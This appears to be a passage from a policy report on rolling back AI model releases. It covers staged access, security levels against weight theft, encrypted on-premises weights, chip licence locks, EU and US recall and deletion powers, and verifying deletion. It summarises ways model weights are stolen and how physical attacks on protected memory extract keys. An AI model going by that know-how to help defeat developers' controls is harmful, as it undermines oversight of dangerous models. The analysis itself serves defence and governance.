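| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

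According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants have to prove their identity, and the company generally keeps records of their requests. It may narrow or withdraw access if it detects policy violations. The caps on users address a problem from April, when thousands of employees at the first Glasswing partners probably had access. Anthropic also knows far more about these users than it did about Fable 5's customers in June, so it could shut out one organisation without shutting out everyone.

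OpenAI runs a similar programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small hospital that never applies, or can't meet the conditions, has to use a weaker model.

As long as only the developer and its cloud partners hold the weights, staged access lets them cut off every user and keeps it possible to delete every copy. Vetted users can still save the model's answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation, and rivals can still build their own models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests five months later, so defenders had a few months to fix the flaws they found.

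A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up both kinds of rollback. The developer can still slow the spread by halting downloads, and make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

### Guarding the weights against theft

Staged access does little good if someone steals the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 ways to steal them, in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as stealing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing the building by military force. A spy can also plug in a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. Attackers have used the vast majority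 of these methods in the real world. A developer with excellent network security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer.

RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login checks beyond a password, records of who opened the weights |
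| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, attacks staged by outside testers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, physical limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage cut off from all networks except for live service, eight independent layers of defence |

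The higher levels could be expensive. As one SL4 measure, RAND suggests cables so slow that all the data leaving a protected site in a year would add up to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. A thief would then need about 20 years to send out the whole file. But for a one-terabyte model, the limit is 1.6 kilobytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of text per second. A single busy server can exceed that, so a popular service would need many protected sites or a looser limit. The experts disagreed sharply. Some thought developers could impose such limits without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought the limits both harmful and ineffective.

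They also disagreed about the top two levels in general. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in March, is a set of 43 requirements with a target date of 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to plan.

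Outsiders can only estimate how well the leading developers protect their weights now. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published in the newsletter attacksurfaceai after outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts them at roughly SL3. The companies' own publications are vaguer. According to the newsletter ailabwatch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but gives no details. Anthropic has described its standard as protecting against "most attackers". If SL3 is about right, these companies can probably protect their weights from criminals but not from a serious effort by a major intelligence service.

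Even a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. Suppose each serious operation to steal a developer's weights has a 5% chance of success, and a state tries 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Good security keeps copy rollback possible, since a developer can delete every copy of a model only if it knows where they all are. It does much less to protect the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) listed 44 ways to steal such methods, and noted that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of the methods on. Security also doesn't stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original's outputs.

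### Encrypted weights on a customer's machine

Some organisations won't send sensitive data to a developer's servers, so in the past they usually had to choose an open-weight model. Confidential computing lets them run a closed model on their own machines without being able to read the weights. The processor and the AI chips hold the weights in protected memory that even the machine's administrators can't inspect.

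Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the weights get into that area:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the customer and keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine starts the protected area and loads the approved software into it.
3. The chips produce a signed report of what they are and what software they have loaded.
4. A verification service compares the report with values that it knows to be good.
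5. If they match, the developer's key service sends the key into the protected memory.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and starts to answer requests.

To withdraw the model, the developer stops issuing keys. Any backups a customer has made won't run without a key. This avoids the main difficulty of a recall, which is getting every customer to agree to delete their copies. As long as nobody has extracted the key or the decrypted weights, access rollback is complete and nearly as good as copy rollback.

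A machine that is already running has its key, however, and could keep working until it restarts. To prevent this, the developer can write the software to request permission regularly, such as once a day, and shut down if it gets none. The developer could then withdraw the model within a day, but a hospital whose connection failed for two days would also lose it.

Google offers Gemini on customers' own premises with this protection, using Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April, the cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would run Gemini in its data centres for government and business customers. For customers who never connect their server to an outside network, Cirrascale updates the model by wiping the old server and delivering a new one, according to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. The developer can't cut off such a server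 remotely, so withdrawing the model would probably mean collecting the machine with the customer's cooperation.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chips also support confidential computing, but not every AI chip does. Jang reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet have it. Anthropic uses TPUs as well as chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and a thief needs only one poorly protected copy.

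Physical access is the most serious weakness. Researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors by placing a device between the processor and its memory and recording the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. On Intel machines, these included the keys a processor uses to prove it is protected. With those, an attacker can also get around Nvidia's protection and run AI software on an unprotected machine that still passes the check. A developer's key service would then send the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it. Intel (2025) responded that it had never designed its protection to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

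Encryption works well against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but a customer who runs the model on their own premises has physical access to the machine and, with enough skill and time, may be able to defeat it. The developer has to worry about every site, because one successful extraction releases the weights for good. If 1,000 customers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting the weights, the chance that nobody does is only 37%.

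Encryption can also make distillation easier. In the arrangement that Nvidia recommends, the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, and the customer relies less on pay-per-request access. A customer could therefore collect millions of answers in private. The developer could build a request limit into the approved software or use defences that make answers less useful for training, but it could not detect a distillation campaign from its own records, the way Anthropic and OpenAI did.

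### Chips that need a licence

Encryption doesn't stop someone who steals a model's decrypted weights from running them on any suitable hardware. Some researchers therefore want to put a lock on the chip itself.

In a 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined a scheme called offline licensing. A regulator or the chipmaker issues a licence, which is a signed message that lets one specific chip do a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts its own work, and stops or slows down once it has used up the allowance, until the owner gets another licence. The chip doesn't need a network connection because someone can deliver the licence on a memory stick.

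Suppose a chip's licence covers 30 days of work at full speed. If the regulator refuses to renew it, an owner who uses the chip constantly has to stop within a month, but one who uses it a tenth of the time can continue for ten months.

This scheme licenses an owner, but stopping a particular model is harder. The chip could run only models with an approved signature, which would block stolen weights but also every model a student trains at home until somebody approves it. Or the chip could run everything except models on a banned list, but a list of fingerprints would miss any altered copy. Recognising a model by its calculations isn't easy either, because the chip mostly performs long series of multiplications, much as it would for a weather forecast.

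None of the leading AI chips is publicly known to have such a lock. Many of the parts exist, including the signed reports that confidential computing relies on, but a lock would have to hold out for years against an owner who wants to break it. Politicians have concentrated on the more modest step of checking where chips are. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to require exported chips to confirm their location. That December, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could do this. Knowing a chip's location doesn't let a regulator switch it off, and Nvidia opposes giving anyone that power. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any built-in kill switch. Foreign buyers may object too. A few days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in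 one of its chips.

If the locks worked, they would allow a limited form of access rollback even after the weights had leaked, which none of the other measures can do. People would still have their copies but would need an unlocked machine to run them. The locks would not stop anyone from distilling the model into one small enough for a home computer, or from rebuilding it on unlocked chips.

A great many chips are unlocked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about four million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100. Kimi K3, compressed to half a byte per weight, would fit in the memory of 18 H100s, so those four million chips alone could hold more than 200,000 copies.

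If every new chip had a lock and the total computing power ever sold doubled each year, unlocked chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But those that had not worn out would still be usable, and a small group needs only a few dozen to run one stolen model. Chipmakers might be able to add a lock to some older chips through a software update, but owners could refuse to install it. Cloud companies own many of the older chips and can turn a customer away without a lock. Chips in private hands or in countries that would not enforce a lock requirement are harder to control, and their owners have the least reason to accept an update.

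## Legal powers to withdraw, recall or destroy a model

A developer that still controls its weights can withdraw a model whenever it likes. Some governments have, and others are considering, the power to make it do so when it would rather not. They can give four kinds of order:

| Order | Who has to act | What it aims to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: stop offering the model | The developer and distributors | Access for new users |
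| Recall: get the model back from users or disable it | The developer, with its users' help | Access for existing users, and their copies if they give them up |
| Deletion: destroy the model and whatever was built from it | A named company | That company's copies |
| Possession ban: nobody may keep the model | Everyone who has it | Every copy in the country |

Switching off a hosted model both withdraws and recalls it, because users never had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page in a minute, but people who already have the file keep it. None of the four orders is aimed directly at rolling back a capability, since people may be able to do the same task with another model.

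### What recall means in the European Union

The EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider that refuses risks a fine, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

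The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, come under full enforcement only in August 2027.

The Commission will probably start by talking to the provider. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers if these fail. If a provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

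The European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows this only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definitions. They follow European product law, where recalls usually involve physical goods such as cars and household appliances. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it.

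These definitions fit downloaded weights badly. They cover an AI "system", such as a complete chatbot, while Article 93 gives a power over the "model" inside it. A court would probably apply them to models too, but the Act doesn't expressly do so. The Act's definition of "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of recall doesn't cover a hobbyist with the weights on a home computer.

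Both definitions also depend on a measure's aim. A provider that deleted its download page, wrote to every business it knew of and asked other websites to remove their copies could plausibly argue that it had recalled the model, even if thousands of copies survived. If the Commission insisted on results, no provider of a popular open-weight model could comply. Returning a file achieves nothing, since the sender can keep a copy, and the provider can't disable a program on someone else's machine unless it built in a way to do so.

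Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider in their own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most adapters and compressed versions take far less, so the Commission would have no separate provider to ask about them, and the original developer may not know they exist.

A provider could fully carry out a recall if it had prepared for one. For example, if its business customers had only encrypted weights that need a daily key, it could stop issuing keys. A recall under EU law is therefore workable for hosted models and locked copies. With ordinary open weights, the provider can withdraw the model, but anything further depends on what cooperation it can get.

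### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy models they built from data they had no right to use. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep profiting from the model.

The clearest example is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of those former customers, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. It had 90 days to destroy the models, and then had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

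The settlement barely affected the company's ability to recognise faces. Everalbum had by then become Paravision, which sells face recognition to businesses, and it said it had already launched a newer model that used none of Ever's photos. The FTC had secured a copy rollback inside one company, which counted as success because the agency was not trying to stop anyone from recognising faces.

Other orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected about children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the photos of shoppers that its face-recognition system had collected, along with algorithms developed from those photos. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the photos to do the same, but it could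 do this only for companies it could name.

An order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, covered any algorithm derived even partly from that data. Similar wording in an order covering a language model would be very broad, since it could include every student model the company had trained on the original's answers. A regulator would still have to prove where each student model came from, and could enforce the order only against the companies named in it.

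The cost would also be much higher. A face-recognition company can retrain its model on lawful photos fairly cheaply. Replacing a language model that took 10^26 calculations to train would cost about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, before paying for data or staff. A court might hesitate to impose such a loss if only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

### California's shutdown clause and export controls

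California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative that the developer controlled. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modifications of them. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model.

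Developers of open-weight models had feared that early drafts of the bill would make them responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it to rule this out. Under the final version, a developer that had published its weights would have had to shut down only its own copies. It would not have had to shut down stolen copies either. The bill would therefore have guaranteed access rollback only for copies the developer still controlled, which were already the easiest to shut down.

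One measure in SB 1047 could have applied to escaped copies. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. But running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one, so a careful thief could have stayed below the limit.

An export control forbids a developer to give a model to certain people without a licence. In June 2026 such an order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The order could take effect within hours because one company controlled the service. No single company has that control over weights that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced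 closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the department abandoned it that May.

### Making possession a crime

A ban on possession applies to every holder directly, including people the developer doesn't know about. The UK government proposed one for a narrow class of AI tools in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. As introduced, the bill made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

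Whether the offence applies depends on what the tool is for. An adapter trained to produce abuse images would be covered. Stable Diffusion 1.5 presumably would not be, because its makers designed it to produce pictures of all kinds, even though its training data included abuse images and people have misused it. Limiting the offence by purpose makes it practicable, since nobody has a lawful reason to keep the adapter, while many people have lawful reasons to keep the general model. A frontier model that can find software flaws is much more like Stable Diffusion than like the adapter.

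The proposal also created a problem for safety testing, because a developer that wants to check whether its model can produce abuse images may have to make some, which is illegal. In November 2025 the government proposed to let authorised AI companies and child-protection organisations carry out such tests. A ban on possessing a dangerous cyber model would need similar exceptions for people who study it and build defences against it, and each exception would leave another copy that somebody could steal.

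The threat of prison should make holders more likely to delete the file, but the effect on copy rollback depends on how many still refuse. If a ban cut each of 1,000 holders' chance of refusing from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that every copy disappears would rise from almost zero to 37%. Those who still refuse are likely to be the people the government most wants to reach, and a national ban doesn't apply to holders abroad. Police would probably find most illegal models while searching a suspect's computer for something else, since a file on a private disk gives no outward sign.

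Some American politicians have considered much broader bans. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill against importing AI technology developed in China. Commentators thought it could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. In summer 2026 the Trump administration weighed action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

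### Removing Chinese models from American companies

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In their investigation, which began in April, the chairmen also examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announcement. Their main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

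The chairmen warn that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. They base this on experience with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts that another House committee called the companies' equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

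Replacing a model is easier than replacing a radio mast, but finding every product that contains it is harder. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, Notion moved its customers' agents to another model the same day. A company that has adapted a Chinese model with its own data would have to repeat that work on the replacement, which the committee thinks can take months. Products that contain the model are hard to identify because somebody can download it once, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. If companies kept a list of the models inside their products, removing one later could be much quicker than the Huawei programme, so "several years" is better read as a warning about missing records than as a fact about the technology.

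How much such a removal would achieve depends on what the government fears. The committee worries that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers and that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Both dangers fall on the companies that use the models, so an access rollback for lawful businesses is enough to reduce them, even if copies remain elsewhere.

Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do very little about misuse. The committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping Airbnb from using a Chinese model would not have kept that tool from the attacker. Dario Amodei argued in Anthropic's July statement that the people likely to misuse open models are unlikely to be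 legitimate American businesses. His opposition to a ban is more persuasive because his company competes with the Chinese developers and might gain from one.

Existing sanctions have a similar gap. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company but doesn't stop anyone in the United States from downloading what it publishes. The chairmen would close part of this gap by barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, where the government can set rules through contracts and licences.

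### Current proposals for American law

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June of that year for regulating developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Under one of the enforcement options it offers lawmakers, an agency could fine a developer for deploying a model whose risks it had not adequately reduced, and forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases the agency could require limits on the use of models already deployed.

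Anthropic also suggests ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. The agency might have to sue and let a court impose the remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Its power might also be limited to four listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, in an accompanying essay, wanted government to be able to block or reverse a release if the model failed safety standards. Axios covered both documents on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Secretary suspended Fable 5 without using any such procedure.

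OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, gives the government much less power. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a deployment. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time. Without the power to block a release, CAISI would also be poorly placed to reverse one later.

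In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a faster emergency power in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A few named senior officials could halt a model's development or recall a deployed model "from service" if it risked causing severe harm. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

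Under that rule, the letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June would have lapsed on Monday evening unless the government had gone to court. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June. The government might have had trouble persuading a judge to extend them, given what was publicly known about the jailbreak, though it could have shown the court secret evidence. ARI also complains more broadly that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

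ARI's plan covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI acknowledges that only the largest training runs reach 10^26 calculations today, and that better training methods may let models built with less computing match the current frontier. It therefore proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities.

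In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both commercial releases and a company's internal training or use of a frontier model if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgments. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights.

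| Proposal | Power before release | Power after deployment | Main limit on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Possible ban on further models after a violation | Limits on use and access, in extreme cases | Court enforcement, among other options |
| OpenAI, June | Mandatory evaluation, but no power to block | None for CAISI | Developers may release if CAISI is late |
| ARI, August | Emergency halt to development or release | Recall from service | Lapses after 72 hours without a court petition |
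| Amodei, November | Block release or internal training | Block internal use | A defined administrative process |

None of the June and August plans explains how to recall published weights. The powers over deployed models in Anthropic's and ARI's plans suit a service that the developer runs, and OpenAI's security requirement covers only "unreleased" weights. Amodei wrote in the July statement that weights "cannot be withdrawn" once they are out, which explains why he concentrates on tests before release.

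Amodei has compared the regulation he wants with that of aircraft, which must pass technical tests. The comparison works well before release but badly afterwards. America's aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft that airlines already own, because every plane has a registered owner and needs a valid certificate to fly. Downloaded weights have no registered owner and need no certificate to run, so a regulator can't withdraw them in the same way.

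If the government can withdraw hosted models but not published ones, a developer that expects its model to be withdrawn could publish the weights to prevent this. Anthropic's proposed ban on further models would discourage that. But a developer whose published model is too dangerous can never fully correct the violation, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the ban is permanent or ends once the developer has done what it reasonably can.

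### Proving that a model is gone

The Cambridge Analytica case also shows that a promise to delete data can be unreliable. In 2015 Facebook learned that the consultancy had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. It demanded that everyone involved destroy the data, and they certified that they had. In March 2018, shortly before newspapers published the story, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. It sent forensic auditors to the company's London office, but they left the same evening when the UK's data regulator asked them to make way for its own investigation. More than two years had passed since Facebook's demand, and no auditor can establish what happened to every copy in that time.

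Deletion is hard to prove because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. An inspector who finds no weights on a company's machines can't rule out copies elsewhere. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

Random checks help less than one might expect. If a company has 10,000 drives and has hidden the weights on one, an inspector who searches 500 has a 5% chance of finding them. In general, if the inspector searches a fraction f of the drives and copies are on m of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

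P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With ten hidden copies, the same search succeeds about 40% of the time. So random checks are fairly good at catching a careless company that forgot its backups, but poor at catching a dishonest one that kept a single copy. They also work only if the company shows the inspector every drive and the inspector recognises the file. The inspector may not recognise it, because a fingerprint matches only an exact copy and an encrypted file looks like random data.

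An inspector can prove that a drive holds no copy of a model's weights by filling it completely with fresh random data and reading all of it back. If the data all comes back correctly, the drive has no room left for the weights. This works well for a server that a customer has to return, but it can't show whether other drives hold copies.

The company can make deletion much easier to verify if it prepares from the start. It can store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that records every use. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted backup useless, including any the company has forgotten, and the inspector has to examine one device and its records instead of 10,000 drives. Somebody might still have copied the weights while the model was running, because the chips had to hold them in readable form. Software that lets staff use the weights but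 not export them reduces that risk, provided that the company installed it before the first copy left the training cluster.

The European Commission already has some of the access a regulator would need to confirm that a company had deleted a model. When it evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights and to the machines that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also make the provider turn off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's inspectors looked at. The EU created this power to assess models rather than to confirm deletion, but inspectors with that much access could trace where a company had stored its weights.

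People can also reveal copies that a search misses. Anyone who signs a false sworn statement risks prosecution, and a company that secretly keeps a frontier model needs several engineers to stay quiet. Anthropic and ARI both propose legal protection for employees who report violations. A secret copy is also risky to sell, because customers might recognise the model from its answers. These pressures affect a company with a reputation, staff and customers, but have hardly any effect on an anonymous person who keeps a copy on a drive.

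## What a reversibility requirement could demand

A government that wants AI deployments to be reversible has to decide what it wants to be able to undo. It could adopt any of four rules, alone or together:

- A capability guarantee: after a withdrawal, a dangerous task must cost a named group as much as it did before the release.
- A cut-off guarantee: the developer must be able to end all access to the model within a fixed time.
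- An evidence rule: the developer must produce stronger evidence of safety before any step that it cannot undo, such as publishing weights.
- A defence-first rule: defenders must be ready for the likely harm before the release.

| Rule | Hosted model | Model on customers' machines | Open weights | Published methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability guarantee | Fails once a rival offers a similar model | Fails for the same reason | Fails | Fails |
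| Cut-off guarantee | Works within hours | Works if every copy regularly needs a new key | Fails after the first download | Nothing to switch off |
| Evidence rule | Matters least, though users keep the answers | Should include attempts to extract the weights | Matters most, because publication is final | Hard to enforce, since many people can publish |
| Defence-first rule | Easiest, because the host can admit defenders first | Possible with chosen customers | Works only if defenders finish before publication | Works for a single finding, such as a software flaw, but less well for a general training method |

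The cut-off guarantee fails for open weights because a host has none of the powers over a downloaded copy that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists, from limiting requests to discontinuing the model.

No developer can honestly give the capability guarantee, since it doesn't control what rivals release. A regulator could ask for an estimate instead. The developer would name a task and a group of likely attackers, then estimate how much more the task would cost those attackers after a withdrawal and how many months the increase would last. Outsiders could check the estimate later, but a regulator could hardly punish a developer whose estimate was wrong because a competitor had moved faster than expected.

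### The cut-off guarantee in measurable terms

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) took the way companies respond to computer break-ins and adapted it for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They want developers to set triggers, decide who may act and agree on fallbacks with customers before anything goes wrong. They exclude openly published models, for which they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

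A regulator could turn this advice into terms that an inspector can check. With illustrative numbers, the developer would have to:

1. End access for any one customer within an hour of a valid order, and for everyone within six hours.
2. Rehearse the cut-off every month on a random sample of accounts, on every platform that sells the model.
3. Keep a weaker model ready and test that customers' software can switch to it.
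4. Keep a register of every organisation and site that holds the weights, including encrypted copies and backups.
5. Name the events that trigger a cut-off and the people who may order one, at least one of whom is always on duty.
6. Monitor for distillation and report any campaign above a stated size.

A six-hour deadline is realistic for a hosted model, since Willison's script lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the government's letter. It is too short for encrypted copies that fetch a new key once a day. The regulator could allow a day for those copies or require them to fetch keys more often, but with more frequent renewal, a hospital would lose the model after a shorter network failure.

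Without drills, a developer might discover only during an emergency that one cloud partner never received the cut-off instruction. But a few successful drills are weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. A procedure that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 successes in a row. That is practical only if drills cause little disruption, for example by moving a few accounts to the fallback model for an hour.

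The rule should also count partial measures, because a developer that can only switch a model off for everyone is likely to hesitate longer before acting. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe four steps short of a shutdown: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features and forbidding certain uses. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly request limit, and people start using the model to run a political destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

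The register of holders is meant to support copy rollback. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions watermarks in a model's weights that identify a copy even after it has been modified. If a developer gave each registered holder a different watermark, it could tell whose copy had leaked. The developer still couldn't get the leaked copy back, so after the first leak the register would no longer cover every copy.

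Triggers need to be specific. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed over whether to judge Fable 5 by what one jailbreak had extracted or by everything the model could do. A trigger agreed in advance might be a jailbreak that lets outsiders do a listed task no openly available model can do. The technique in Amazon's report would probably not have met that test, but officials could have argued for a lower threshold before the release.

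Monitoring for distillation tells the regulator how much of the capability may already have left, and so how much a cut-off could still achieve.

Developers have reasons not to do any of this voluntarily. A company that withdraws its model may lose revenue, damage its reputation and face lawsuits, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that less careful competitors may overtake it. A rule that binds every developer in a market removes part of that disadvantage.

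### Why irreversible choices call for more evidence

The argument for an evidence rule comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied choices that nobody can take back, such as building on wild land. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The planners don't know how much people will value the forests in twenty years. Henry proved that if they rely on an average estimate, they will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average doesn't account for the planners' ability to decide again when they know more, which they have only if they keep the forest.

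The same reasoning applies to a model release. Suppose a release yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With a probability of 0.2, the model proves harmful, in which case it yields no benefit in the second period and causes a loss of 60.

- Irreversible release is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 10 + 8 − 12 = 6.
- Waiting until the truth is known, then releasing only a harmless model, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
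- Release that the developer can fully switch off is worth 10 + 8 = 18, because the harm never happens.

A developer that compared only releasing now (worth 6) with never releasing (worth 0) would release now, and would miss that waiting is worth more than either. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best choice available today. In this example, that gain is 2.

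Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of the information itself, for somebody who has held back in the first period:

value of information = E[max(release, hold)] − max(E[release], E[hold])

Here E is the average over what might turn out to be true. Someone who knows the truth in the second period gets 10 from releasing a harmless model and 0 from holding back a harmful one, for an average of 8. Someone who has to choose without knowing would average 8 − 12 = −4 from releasing and 0 from holding back, so they hold back. The information is therefore worth 8 − 0 = 8. Its value is never below 0, because a person can ignore it.

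Most switches are imperfect. If switching off prevents a share r of the harm, the release is worth

18 − 12(1 − r)

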